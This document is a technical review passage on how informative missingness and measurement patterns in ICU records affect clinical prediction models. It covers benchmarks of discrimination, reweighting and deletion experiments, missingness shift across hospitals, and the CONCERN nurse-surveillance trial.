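In a shuffle test, the researcher groups records by hour and measurement pattern, swaps values between patients within each group, and runs the trained model again. Each patient's pattern stays the same, so the drop in AUROC measures how much the model's ranking depended on information in the values that the pattern does not contain.

Suppose two patients have been in the ICU for 12 hours, and each had a lactate test at hours 3 and 9. The first patient's lactate rose from 2.0 to 4.5 mmol/L, and the second's fell from 2.0 to 1.2. The first patient later needs a vasopressor. Now exchange the two patients' lactate values. A model that relies on those values ranks the first patient higher before the exchange and the second higher after it. A model that uses only the timing of the tests gives both patients the same score before and after the exchange.

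The researcher should exchange all of each patient's values together. Exchanging lactate alone could combine a severe lactate rise with normal blood gases, and the model might do badly because its training data included no such patient.

Two patients rarely have identical patterns across 26 variables and 48 hours. The researcher has to match on something coarser, such as the number of times each test was done in the last six hours, so the shuffle also changes some of the pattern. Even with perfect matching, a high AUROC after the shuffle doesn't prove that the model ignored physiology. If doctors repeat the lactate only when the first result is high, everyone with a repeat has a high first result, and exchanging those results changes little.

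### The AUROC that the case mix allows

Benchmark values help researchers judge whether an AUROC is high or low for a given group of patients. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed them in *External validity of risk models* to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect coefficients, and demonstrated them on two trials in patients with brain injuries.

One benchmark is the *model-based concordance*, the AUROC to expect if every predicted risk were right. It needs no outcomes. For patients i and j with predicted risks p_i and p_j, the chance that i has the event and j does not is p_i × (1 − p_j). Adding up these chances gives

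model-based concordance = (sum over pairs with p_i > p_j) ÷ (sum over all ordered pairs)

with ties counting half. For three patients with risks of 10%, 20% and 50%, the correctly ordered pairs add up to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.03. The pairs in the wrong order add up to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.23. The result is 1.03 ÷ 1.26 = 0.82. With risks of 20%, 25% and 35%, it would be only 0.63. The formula Φ(s ÷ √2) is a shortcut to the same quantity when the log-odds follow a normal distribution.

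The second benchmark that Nieboer and colleagues describe is the AUROC after refitting the model's coefficients on the new patients' data. It measures how well the same inputs could rank those patients by risk.

Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.73 on dense records and 0.82 on sparse ones, while its model-based concordance is 0.73 and 0.87. Patients with sparse records would be much easier to rank, but the model's AUROC for them would be 0.05 lower than its predictions imply. The model would be working less well on the sparse records despite its higher AUROC there.

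Among published models for patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the patients used to develop them to 0.70 in independent patients. The median model-based concordance in the independent patients was 0.71, so most of the decline came from a narrower case mix.

The benchmark depends entirely on the predicted risks, so if a model exaggerates the differences between patients, its model-based concordance will be too high. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (2019) describes a correction. The researcher estimates the calibration intercept and slope in the new patients, uses them to adjust the log-odds, and calculates the concordance from the adjusted risks. This corrects errors in the overall level and spread of the risks, but not errors that affect only some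 patients, such as those without a lactate result.

*Model-Based ROC Curve* applies the same idea to the whole ROC curve. If the model is well calibrated, the observed curve should match the model-based one apart from chance differences.

These benchmarks can't be used to tell whether a model's predictions depend on physiology or on the measurement pattern. A well-calibrated model will pass even if the spread in its predicted risks comes from test orders. Detecting this still requires a baseline model that uses the measurement pattern without the measured values.

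### Measuring how different the patients are

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) recommends measuring how much two groups of patients differ before interpreting a model's performance in them. One method is to fit a *membership model*, which predicts the group each patient came from using the original model's inputs and the outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the groups are similar. The other method is to compare the mean and standard deviation of the original model's predicted log-odds in the two groups.

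They tried both on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, developed on 1,295 patients. In the first of three validation groups, the membership model's AUROC was only 0.56, and the standard deviations of the log-odds were almost the same (1.45 and 1.47). Good performance in that group mainly shows that the result can be reproduced in similar patients. The other two groups had membership AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.68 and a wider spread of risk, so performance in those groups shows whether the model works in different patients.

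The event rate did not reliably reflect these differences. The third group had nearly the same rate of clots as the development group (23% and 22%), but its patients came from hospital care instead of primary care. The first group's patients were similar to those in the development group, but only 16% had clots.

For missingness strata, the researcher can use dense records as one group and sparse records as the other. The membership model must not receive missingness indicators, counts or filled values that reveal the gaps, because these encode the definition of the strata and would let it separate them almost perfectly. Age, diagnosis, reason for admission and treatment at the time are better inputs. A high AUROC would then show that the strata contain different kinds of patient, but not whether those differences caused the difference in the original model's performance.

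### Reweighting two strata to the same risks

Reweighting makes two strata comparable by counting some patients more than others. In this invented example, each stratum has 1,000 patients, and the model assigns only three levels of risk:

| Predicted risk | Dense: patients (events) | Sparse: patients (events) | Weight for sparse | Reweighted sparse: patients (events) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
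| 2% | 300 (6) | 600 (24) | 0.5 | 300 (12) |
| 10% | 600 (60) | 200 (20) | 3 | 600 (60) |
| 40% | 100 (40) | 200 (70) | 0.5 | 100 (35) |

Before reweighting, the AUROC is 0.731 on dense records and 0.769 on sparse ones. The sparse stratum has more patients at the extremes, who are easier to tell apart.

Each weight is the number of dense patients at that level of risk divided by the number of sparse ones. After reweighting, the sparse stratum has 107 events and 893 non-events, or 95,551 pairs. Counting ties as half:

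- the 35 events at 40% risk each score 288 + 540 + 32.5 = 860.5 points;
- the 60 events at 10% each score 288 + 270 = 558;
- the 12 events at 2% each score 144.

The total is 65,325.5 points, so the AUROC is 65,325.5 ÷ 95,551 = 0.684. With the same distribution of predicted risk, the order reverses and the model does worse on the sparse records. This is because, in those records, 4% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% had the event, as did only 35% of patients with a predicted risk of 40%.

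Weighting makes this comparison less precise. The 200 sparse patients at 10% risk count three times each, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 500 equally weighted patients. If one stratum has no patients at some level of risk, weighting cannot match the strata at that level.

Weighting by the model's own predictions can also hide a real loss of skill. Missing tests narrow the spread of a calibrated model's predictions, and reweighting the sparse stratum to match the wider spread in the dense stratum would remove some of that effect. It is safer to weight by characteristics that staff record equally well for everyone, such as age, diagnosis and reason for admission, though these describe a patient's current risk less precisely.

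### Deleting measurements from dense records

Researchers can measure how missing data affect a model's performance by deleting measurements from dense records and scoring the same patients again. Their outcomes and true risks stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the deletion. Comparing naturally dense records with naturally sparse ones cannot isolate this effect, because the patients and the reasons for the gaps also differ.

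Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.73 on dense records, 0.70 after the researcher thins them to the level of the sparse ones, and 0.82 on naturally sparse records. Thinning lowers the AUROC by 0.03. The AUROC is 0.12 higher on the naturally sparse records than on the thinned ones, which are equally sparse but come from different patients. Something other than the amount of data must explain that difference, such as case mix or informative gaps.

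A 2026 study deleted increasing amounts of data from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and the PhysioNet 2012 dataset to imitate all three classes of missing data. Performance generally fell as more data were deleted, and fell further when the deletions were not at random. Models that accept missing values directly were more robust than one that relied on filling them in. Removing clinical notes usually reduced performance more than removing measurements. This may be because notes summarise the patient's condition, but they can also record what the doctor already suspected.

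The results depend on which values the researcher deletes. A rule that mainly deletes abnormal values removes the most useful ones, whereas doctors tend to skip tests they expect to be normal. Random deletion scatters single gaps across the record, but a real patient may miss a whole panel of tests or every reading during a scan. Copying the gaps from a naturally sparse record onto a dense one, at the same hour of stay, is more realistic.

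Qian, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Random Missingness* that even technical details of how values are deleted can change which gap-filling method looks best. They compared 11 methods on the PhysioNet 2012 data. SAITS had the lowest average error, 0.211 on a standardised scale, when they hid a new selection of measured values in each round of training. When they chose the hidden values once, before training, its error was 0.267 and two other methods did better. The method that filled gaps most accurately also did not necessarily give the best predictions of death.

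Deleting values can mislead a model as well as deprive it of data. If the model has learned that untested patients are usually healthy, deleting a sick patient's lactate result makes that patient look healthier. Retraining the model on records with deleted values lets it learn that these gaps are uninformative, which gives a better estimate of how much the values contribute to its performance. Testing without retraining shows what might happen during a temporary failure of the laboratory's computer link.

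### Uncertain predictions in the most-tested patients

A good AUROC can hide poor reliability in one stratum. The ordering preprint tested this with *prediction sets*, which list the outcomes that a model does not rule out. For death in hospital, a set can contain "dies", "survives", both or neither. The researchers used patients with known outcomes to choose a threshold at which 90% of the sets should contain the true outcome, and then checked four equal-sized groups of test patients:

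| Amount of testing | Death: sets with the true outcome | Sepsis: sets with the true outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Second quarter | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Third quarter | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| Highest quarter | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The prediction sets missed the true outcome for about a quarter of the most-tested patients, who include many of the sickest. This problem isn't visible in the results for all patients, where coverage for death was almost exactly 90% and the model's AUROC was 0.934.

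Most of these errors were for patients who survived but whose sets did not include survival. The sets were wrong for about 2,920 patients in the highest quarter, but only 1,088 patients died in the entire test set, so at least 1,800 of the errors were for survivors.

Choosing a separate threshold for each quarter of patients brought coverage to between 89.2% and 90.9% for all four outcomes in the study. This makes the stated reliability accurate in each group, but it does not give the model more information about hard-to-predict patients. Coverage for death also varied with age, from 97.2% in the youngest quarter to 81.3% in the oldest, so the amount of testing is not the only characteristic worth checking.

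### Similar AUROCs and different alert lists

Two models can have the same AUROC but lead staff to different patients. Swapping the scores of two patients without sepsis leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it can put one on the alert list and take the other off.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, measured how often this happens when only the method of filling gaps changes. They trained the same type of model on the PhysioNet 2019 data with each method, and each time flagged the 1,211 test patients (10%) with the highest scores. They compared the lists by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

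Eight of the methods fill gaps with averages or statistical estimates, giving 28 pairs to compare. In 22 of these pairs, the AUROCs did not differ significantly, but the similarity between the two lists was only 0.518 to 0.750. In the least similar of those 22 pairs, the AUROCs were 0.788 and 0.797, and the two methods shared about 830 of the 1,211 patients on each list.

Carry-forward differed most from the other methods, with similarities of 0.40 to 0.45, and had the highest AUROC, 0.816. But the septic patients whom only carry-forward flagged tended to get late warnings. In one comparison, their median warning came 5 hours before the recorded onset, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom both methods flagged. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that carry-forward may preserve a real warning sign, or may keep an old abnormal value in the record after the patient has improved.

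Most of the disagreement was about patients without sepsis, so changing the method mainly exchanged one set of false alarms for another. Some of the disagreement may be training noise. The study used one random seed throughout and did not measure how much two lists differ when the filling method stays the same. Two closely related methods, which differ mainly in how they add random noise, produced lists with a similarity of only 0.750. A hospital that changes its filling method should compare the old list with the new one, and both with the list from a retrained copy of the old model.

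The number of alarms matters too. At a threshold that detected 80% of the hours before sepsis in MIMIC-IV, Do and colleagues' models raised 0.25 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, or six a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced this to about one and a half a day, while the AUROC stayed at 0.84.

### What reporting guidelines require

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how they handled missing data and report performance with confidence intervals. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of these models, assess whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately.

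Researchers can meet the reporting requirement without examining informative missingness. Farooq marks the missing-data item as complete, and the accompanying code drops any variable missing in more than half of the stays and fills the remaining gaps with the median. Neither guideline specifically requires results by missingness level or a baseline that excludes measured values, so researchers who want readers to judge a model's skill have to add them.

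## Whether the measurement signal survives at other hospitals and in use

A model that uses the measurement pattern depends on staff measuring patients the way they did in the training data. If doctors at another hospital order tests for different reasons, or doctors at the same hospital change their habits, the model's predictions can become less accurate even if the patients' illnesses are the same.

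### How a test order changes its meaning

A *missingness shift* occurs when the probability that a value is missing, given everything else about the patient, differs between the training data and the setting where a hospital uses the model. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, point out that the models that predict best are often those that rely on informative missing values. A change in why values are missing can therefore worsen the predictions of the models that looked best in testing.

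An invented example shows the size of the problem. At three hospitals, 10% of patients are ill, and doctors suspect illness in 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. The hospitals differ only in how readily doctors order a lactate test:

| Hospital | Suspected patients tested | Other patients tested | Risk if tested | Risk if untested | AUROC of the order alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
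| Training hospital | 90% | 30% | 17% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Hospital with few tests | 45% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Hospital with a protocol | 100% | 100% | 10% | – | 0.50 |

The risks follow from Bayes' rule:

odds of illness after an order = odds before × P(order | ill) ÷ P(order | well)

At the training hospital, 78% of ill patients and 42% of well ones have an order, so an order raises the odds of illness from 0.111 to 0.206, a risk of 17%. A model trained there would assign untested patients at the second hospital a 4% risk, when their true risk is 7%. At the third hospital, it would assign every patient a 17% risk.

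Test orders carry information here because they reflect doctors' suspicions that are not in the record. If doctors decided from the recorded blood pressure alone, an order would add no information beyond that pressure. A hospital with a different cut-off would then test different patients, but the risk at each pressure would stay the same, and so would the best possible prediction.

New protocols affect only some missing values. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) gives the example of emergency departments that treat accident victims. Staff may skip a measurement because the patient seems stable, but if the measurement becomes routine, a missing value no longer suggests stability. A new protocol for blood tests will not change the fact that an unconscious patient cannot tell staff about a clotting disorder.

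Clinicians can also change their testing because of the model. A doctor who learns that a cholesterol test raises a patient's score may change when they order one, and an order then gives different information about the patient than it did in the training data. Groenwold expects this more from a paper score chart, which shows its inputs, than from software that only flags high-risk patients. Software can still create a feedback loop. If an alert prompts a nurse to request a lactate test, and the model treats the request as a sign that staff suspect illness, the patient's next score rises even though their condition has not changed.

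### When the record hides its gaps

Record-keeping can change while care stays the same. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2023) studies the case where two datasets differ only in how values go missing. Its motivating example comes from a regional healthcare provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19. The provider's records marked only 40.5% of them as vaccinated, and the rest could be unvaccinated or could have had a vaccination that nobody entered.

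Zhou and colleagues show that a missingness shift becomes a *covariate shift* if the inputs include an indicator for every missing value. The mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs keep the same risk. This does not hold in the lactate example, where patients with the same order have a risk of 17% at one hospital and 24% at another. The result fits changes in record-keeping better than changes in doctors' judgement.

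Without indicators, even the best possible model for the first dataset can do arbitrarily worse on the second than always predicting the average outcome. Suppose an outcome equals 100 times the difference between two readings that are both close to 5, and a model learns this rule perfectly. If the second hospital stops recording one of the readings and its software enters zero instead, the model predicts about 500 for patients whose true outcomes are near zero.

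### Groenwold's synthetic patients

Groenwold measured the effect of a missingness shift with simulated data, in which the true risks are known. Each of 20,000 subjects had two characteristics, x and u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The record could contain x, as it might contain a cholesterol value, but never u. The probabilities were

P(event) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(5 − 3x − 5u))

P(x is missing) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3 + 2x + 2u + 4xu))

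So subjects with high x and u had more events and fewer missing values. About 34% had the event, and about half had no recorded x.

Groenwold built logistic regression models in several ways. Two filled the gaps with zero or with the average and added a missingness indicator. One used only subjects with a recorded x. Another used *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap with a plausible value drawn at random from a statistical model. All of them then predicted events in 20,000 new subjects with the same risks but different gaps:

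| Gaps in the new data | Missingness indicator | Recorded x only | Multiple imputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same causes as before | 0.699 | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random half of subjects | 0.541 | 0.662 | 0.663 |
| Everyone | 0.500 | – | – |

When the gaps were unchanged, the indicator model had a higher AUROC than a model trained and tested with every x recorded (0.699 versus 0.663). The gaps depended partly on u, an unmeasured characteristic, so they gave the model information about it.

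When the gaps became random, the indicator model's AUROC fell to 0.541 because the model had learned to rank almost everyone with a missing x below everyone with a recorded one. In a quarter of the pairs of subjects that AUROC compares, both have a recorded x, and the model orders 66.3% of these pairs correctly. In another quarter, both lack x and tie, which counts as half correct. In the remaining half, only one subject has a recorded x, and the model is right 50% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 × 0.663 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.541.

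The last two columns make the alternatives look safer than they are. A model that needs a recorded x cannot score the half of subjects without one, so its AUROC of 0.662 applies only to the other half. Groenwold's multiple imputation used the outcome to fill in x, including in the new data, but a hospital does not know the outcome when it makes a prediction. With x as the only input, filling the random gaps with the average, without using the outcome or the indicator, would give an AUROC of about 0.60, which is above 0.541 but well below 0.663.

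Some of the damage also does not show up in the AUROC. When every new subject had a recorded x, the indicator model ranked them as well as any other model did, but its predicted risks were on average 10 percentage points too high because it had learned to associate a recorded value with high risk. When no new subject had a recorded x, it predicted a risk of about 20% for everyone, which was 15 points too low. These figures come from one artificial dataset with a single recorded predictor, and a real model with dozens of inputs could be affected much less.

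### Better on whole records, worse hour by hour

Results from real hospital data are less dramatic. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), Singh, Sato and Ohkuma tested whether missingness indicators help, using 48,336 records from the PhysioNet 2012 and 2019 challenges. They trained recurrent networks with and without an indicator for every variable, filling missing values with zero in both cases.

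| Task | AUROC with indicators | AUROC without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital, 2012 data | 0.842 | 0.830 | +0.012 |
| Stay longer or shorter than three days, 2012 data | 0.814 | 0.737 | +0.077 |
| Sepsis at any time in the stay, 2019 data | 0.907 | 0.889 | +0.018 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour, 2019 data | 0.757 | 0.766 | −0.009 |

In the first three tasks, the network read the whole record before making one prediction. The indicators raised the AUROC by 0.012 to 0.077 and improved the Brier score. They helped most with length of stay, where the average precision, an estimate of the AUPRC, rose from 0.173 to 0.368. The benefit varied widely between patients. For length of stay, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.862 in patients aged 35 or under, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 in those aged 55 to 65.

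The sepsis networks were trained on data from one hospital system and tested on data from another. Singh and colleagues conclude that the indicators did not harm the model's ability to work elsewhere. The gain of 0.018 shows that the indicators were still useful in the second system, but there are no sepsis results for new patients in the first, so it is unknown how much of the benefit was lost. The task is also a poor guide to early warning, because a network given the whole record has access to every test that doctors ordered after they had recognised the sepsis.

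The fourth task is closer to how a model would be used on a ward. At each hour, the network received only the record up to that point, and the training labels turned positive six hours before the recorded onset. The indicators lowered the AUROC by 0.009. The difference is small and the confidence intervals overlap (0.74 to 0.77 and 0.75 to 0.78), so the safest conclusion is that the indicators brought no benefit. They led to earlier detection of sepsis but also more false alarms.

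Length of stay may have contributed to the false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed in intensive care for about 37 hours on average, compared with 59 for those with it, and hardly anyone without sepsis remained after three days. The predictions of the two networks diverged a little after the second day in both groups. A network that can count hours of measurement could learn that a patient still in intensive care on day three probably has sepsis, which would be false in most hospitals even though it is true in these data.

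The 2019 challenge was a stricter test because the organisers scored the entries on a third hospital system whose data no entrant had seen. Singh and colleagues report that scores fell substantially there, and fell more for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none. The entries differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It agrees with the preregistered sepsis study, in which care-intensity features mattered more across many American hospitals than in Boston.

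### Choosing a method before the gaps change

Researchers usually choose how to handle missing values by comparing methods on held-out patients from the same hospital and years as the training data. This favours methods that exploit informative gaps, because the gaps relate to outcomes in the same way in both sets of patients.

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, made such a comparison for bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are catheters that end in a large vein. They used 30,862 catheter episodes from 2012 and 2013 at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, of which 970 (3.1%) were followed by infection. Each day, their models estimated the risk of infection within the next seven days. With missingness indicators, the AUROC reached 0.782 on the best day, compared with 0.776 when they filled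 gaps with the median and 0.768 by regression. Adding more sophisticated imputation to the indicators raised it only to 0.783.

The indicators performed slightly better, but the test could not show how they would hold up if recording or treatment practices changed. Gao and colleagues split the admissions at random 100 times, so training and test patients always came from the same two years. They acknowledge this problem. For example, if managers required nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a missing check would no longer mean that the nurse had found nothing wrong. Some practices had already changed by the time they wrote. Orders for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and one of the 21 predictors, became rare after 2017, so a model from 2013 would be missing that predictor for nearly every later patient.

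A hospital can detect such changes before any outcomes are known by counting each month how many patients have a value for each input. Retraining the model is not always the right response, and Gao and colleagues advise first finding out whether and how the causes have changed. If alerts lead to earlier treatment and fewer patients with high scores deteriorate, a model retrained on these results would give such patients lower scores and stop raising the alerts that protected them.

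A change in the pattern of gaps can matter even when the gaps contain no information about the outcome. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted either scattered points or one continuous block from 64 datasets, none of which came from hospital records. They used validation data with one kind of gap to choose among three classifiers, then tested the chosen classifier on data with the same kind of gap or the other kind.

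Zhao and colleagues found that validating on data with a different kind of gap from the test data lowered *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct answers averaged over the classes, by 1.14 percentage points. The loss was negligible when 5% of the values were missing and reached 2.46 points at 30%. Most of the loss occurred when the test data had scattered gaps. These numbers do not carry over to intensive care, because the classifiers were trained on complete data and hospital records have many more missing values, in far less random patterns. The shape of the gaps mattered much more than the choice of classifier. Even the best of the three classifiers averaged 81.5% with scattered gaps and 70.4% with blocks of the same total length.

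Predictions that are calibrated on average can similarly be unreliable for some groups of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, 2026) tested prediction sets on GOSSIS, an intensive care dataset from many hospitals. The sets contained the true outcome for 90% of all patients, as intended, but for only 82% of a group with few missing values. They also missed the true outcome too often for the most-tested patients in MIMIC-IV, so a hospital should check the reliability of its predictions separately for patients with dense records.

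### The case for using the signal

The measurement pattern is still a legitimate input. It reflects the judgement of people who can see the patient's colour, hear the breathing and notice that someone who was talkative yesterday is quiet today. Much of this is never recorded as a number, so a model meant to be as accurate as possible would lose evidence by ignoring the pattern.

Nurses, for example, may worry before a patient's vital signs deteriorate, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, which identified ten signs behind that worry. The evidence came from observational and qualitative studies, which cannot show how often such worry is right. A worried nurse still has to persuade a doctor. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes how nurses used to put a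 coloured note at the front of a paper chart or circle a value in red. Electronic records have no equally visible signal, and other staff rarely read the comments nurses type next to their measurements.

A model can also combine clues that no single person has. An order gives the doctor who placed it no new information, as Yang and colleagues' formula implies. But suppose a night nurse checks a patient's breathing twice more than usual, a second nurse writes a comment the next morning, and a junior doctor repeats a blood count in the afternoon. Each may be unaware of what the other two did. If each act doubles the estimated odds of deterioration and the three people judged independently, the odds rise eightfold and a risk of 1% becomes 7.5%. In practice they will have talked to each other or reacted to the same symptom, so the increase would be smaller.

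At Duke University Hospital, nurse managers already use a deterioration score at 8 am and 8 pm to find ward patients who may need intensive care or die within 12 hours. A manager responsible for many beds does not know which tests each doctor ordered or why, so a score that uses the pattern of testing can give the manager new information. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, used 105,198 of the hospital's admissions to compare ways of handling twelve laboratory tests for this score. Five of the tests were missing about half the time and seven about 90% of the time. Methods that treated missing results as potentially informative predicted deterioration better than those that did not.

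### The CONCERN trial

The strongest evidence that a hospital can benefit from this signal comes from a randomised trial of an early warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses). CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains the system's premise that a nurse who is concerned about a patient measures that patient differently. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments, among other signs of closer surveillance, and gives the care team a new risk score every hour.

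*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a pragmatic cluster-randomised trial. The trial took place in ordinary care ("pragmatic") and randomly assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to have the system or not ("cluster-randomised"). Randomising units makes sense because a nurse who uses the score for one patient cannot easily ignore it for another.

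The CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, ran for a year on 74 units in two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the system. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the other units, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The raw death rate was 42% lower, so the 35.6% probably includes an adjustment for differences between the groups.

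The sepsis result is weaker evidence than the death rate, because a system that changes how closely staff watch patients can also change how many sepsis cases they record.

The number of patients makes the trial look more precise than it is. Patients on the same unit share staff and routines, so their outcomes resemble each other. With m patients per unit and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. At about 823 patients per unit, even a correlation of 0.001 would make the trial's 60,893 patients only as informative as about 33,400 independent ones.

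The trial also tested a whole system of care, because staff had to see the CONCERN score, believe it and act on it. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, stresses that the benefit of surveillance may depend on this entire pathway as well as on the algorithm's accuracy. CONCERN is also not a purely value-free model, since its inputs included nurses' notes. The lower death rate therefore does not show that measurement patterns predict deterioration better than vital signs do. Showing that would require a trial comparing two scores with the same display and the same response.

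Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, was enthusiastic but left open whether the findings would generalise, and advised hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. A year is also a short time for habits to change. Once nurses know that extra checks raise a patient's score, some may add checks to get a doctor's attention, and others may avoid them to prevent an alarm. Adding checks for this reason could be useful because it would make an unintended signal deliberate, but the model would need retraining to interpret it.

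### Which uses suit the signal

A model should use the measurement pattern only if its signal exists when the hospital needs the prediction and adds to what the user already knows.

| Use | Does the signal exist in time? | Is it new to the user? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning beds for tomorrow | Yes | Yes, for a planner who does not know the patients |
| Finding ward patients to visit first | Usually | Yes, for a team that did not order the tests |
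| Warning before anyone suspects illness | No | – |
| Warning a doctor when only a nurse is worried | Often | Yes, for the doctor |
| Comparing hospitals' death rates | Yes | The signal biases the comparison |

Bed planning is probably the safest use, because the planner needs to know how many patients will leave or need intensive care, whether or not their doctors already expect it. Length of stay was also the outcome for which Singh and colleagues' indicators helped most. But planners add up the predicted risks, so calibration matters more to them than the AUROC. If the risks of 200 patients were 10 percentage points too high, as in Groenwold's simulation with complete records, the plan would allow for about 20 events that never happen, though the mistake would become obvious within days.

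Doctors' orders are a poor input for an alert meant to come before doctors suspect a problem, because the orders prompted by that suspicion do not exist yet, and the original Epic sepsis model did no better than chance at that stage. Nurses' behaviour can still help if the alert is meant to reach the doctor sooner. In that case, developers should describe the alert as passing on a nurse's concern and measure the warning time from the first sign of that concern.

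Comparing hospitals is the worst use of a model that relies on which tests were ordered. Regulators often divide a hospital's deaths by the number that a model predicts for its patients. Suppose the model assigns a risk of death of 8% to patients who had a blood test and 2% to those who did not, and two hospitals each have 1,000 equally ill patients and 50 deaths. The first hospital tests half of its patients, so the model predicts 40 + 10 = 50 deaths and the ratio is 1.00. The second tests 80%, so the model predicts 64 + 4 = 68 deaths and the ratio is 0.74. The second hospital appears to have prevented 18 deaths only because it tested more patients, and the first could improve its ratio the same way. A fair comparison needs inputs that every hospital records for every patient, such as age and the reason for admission.
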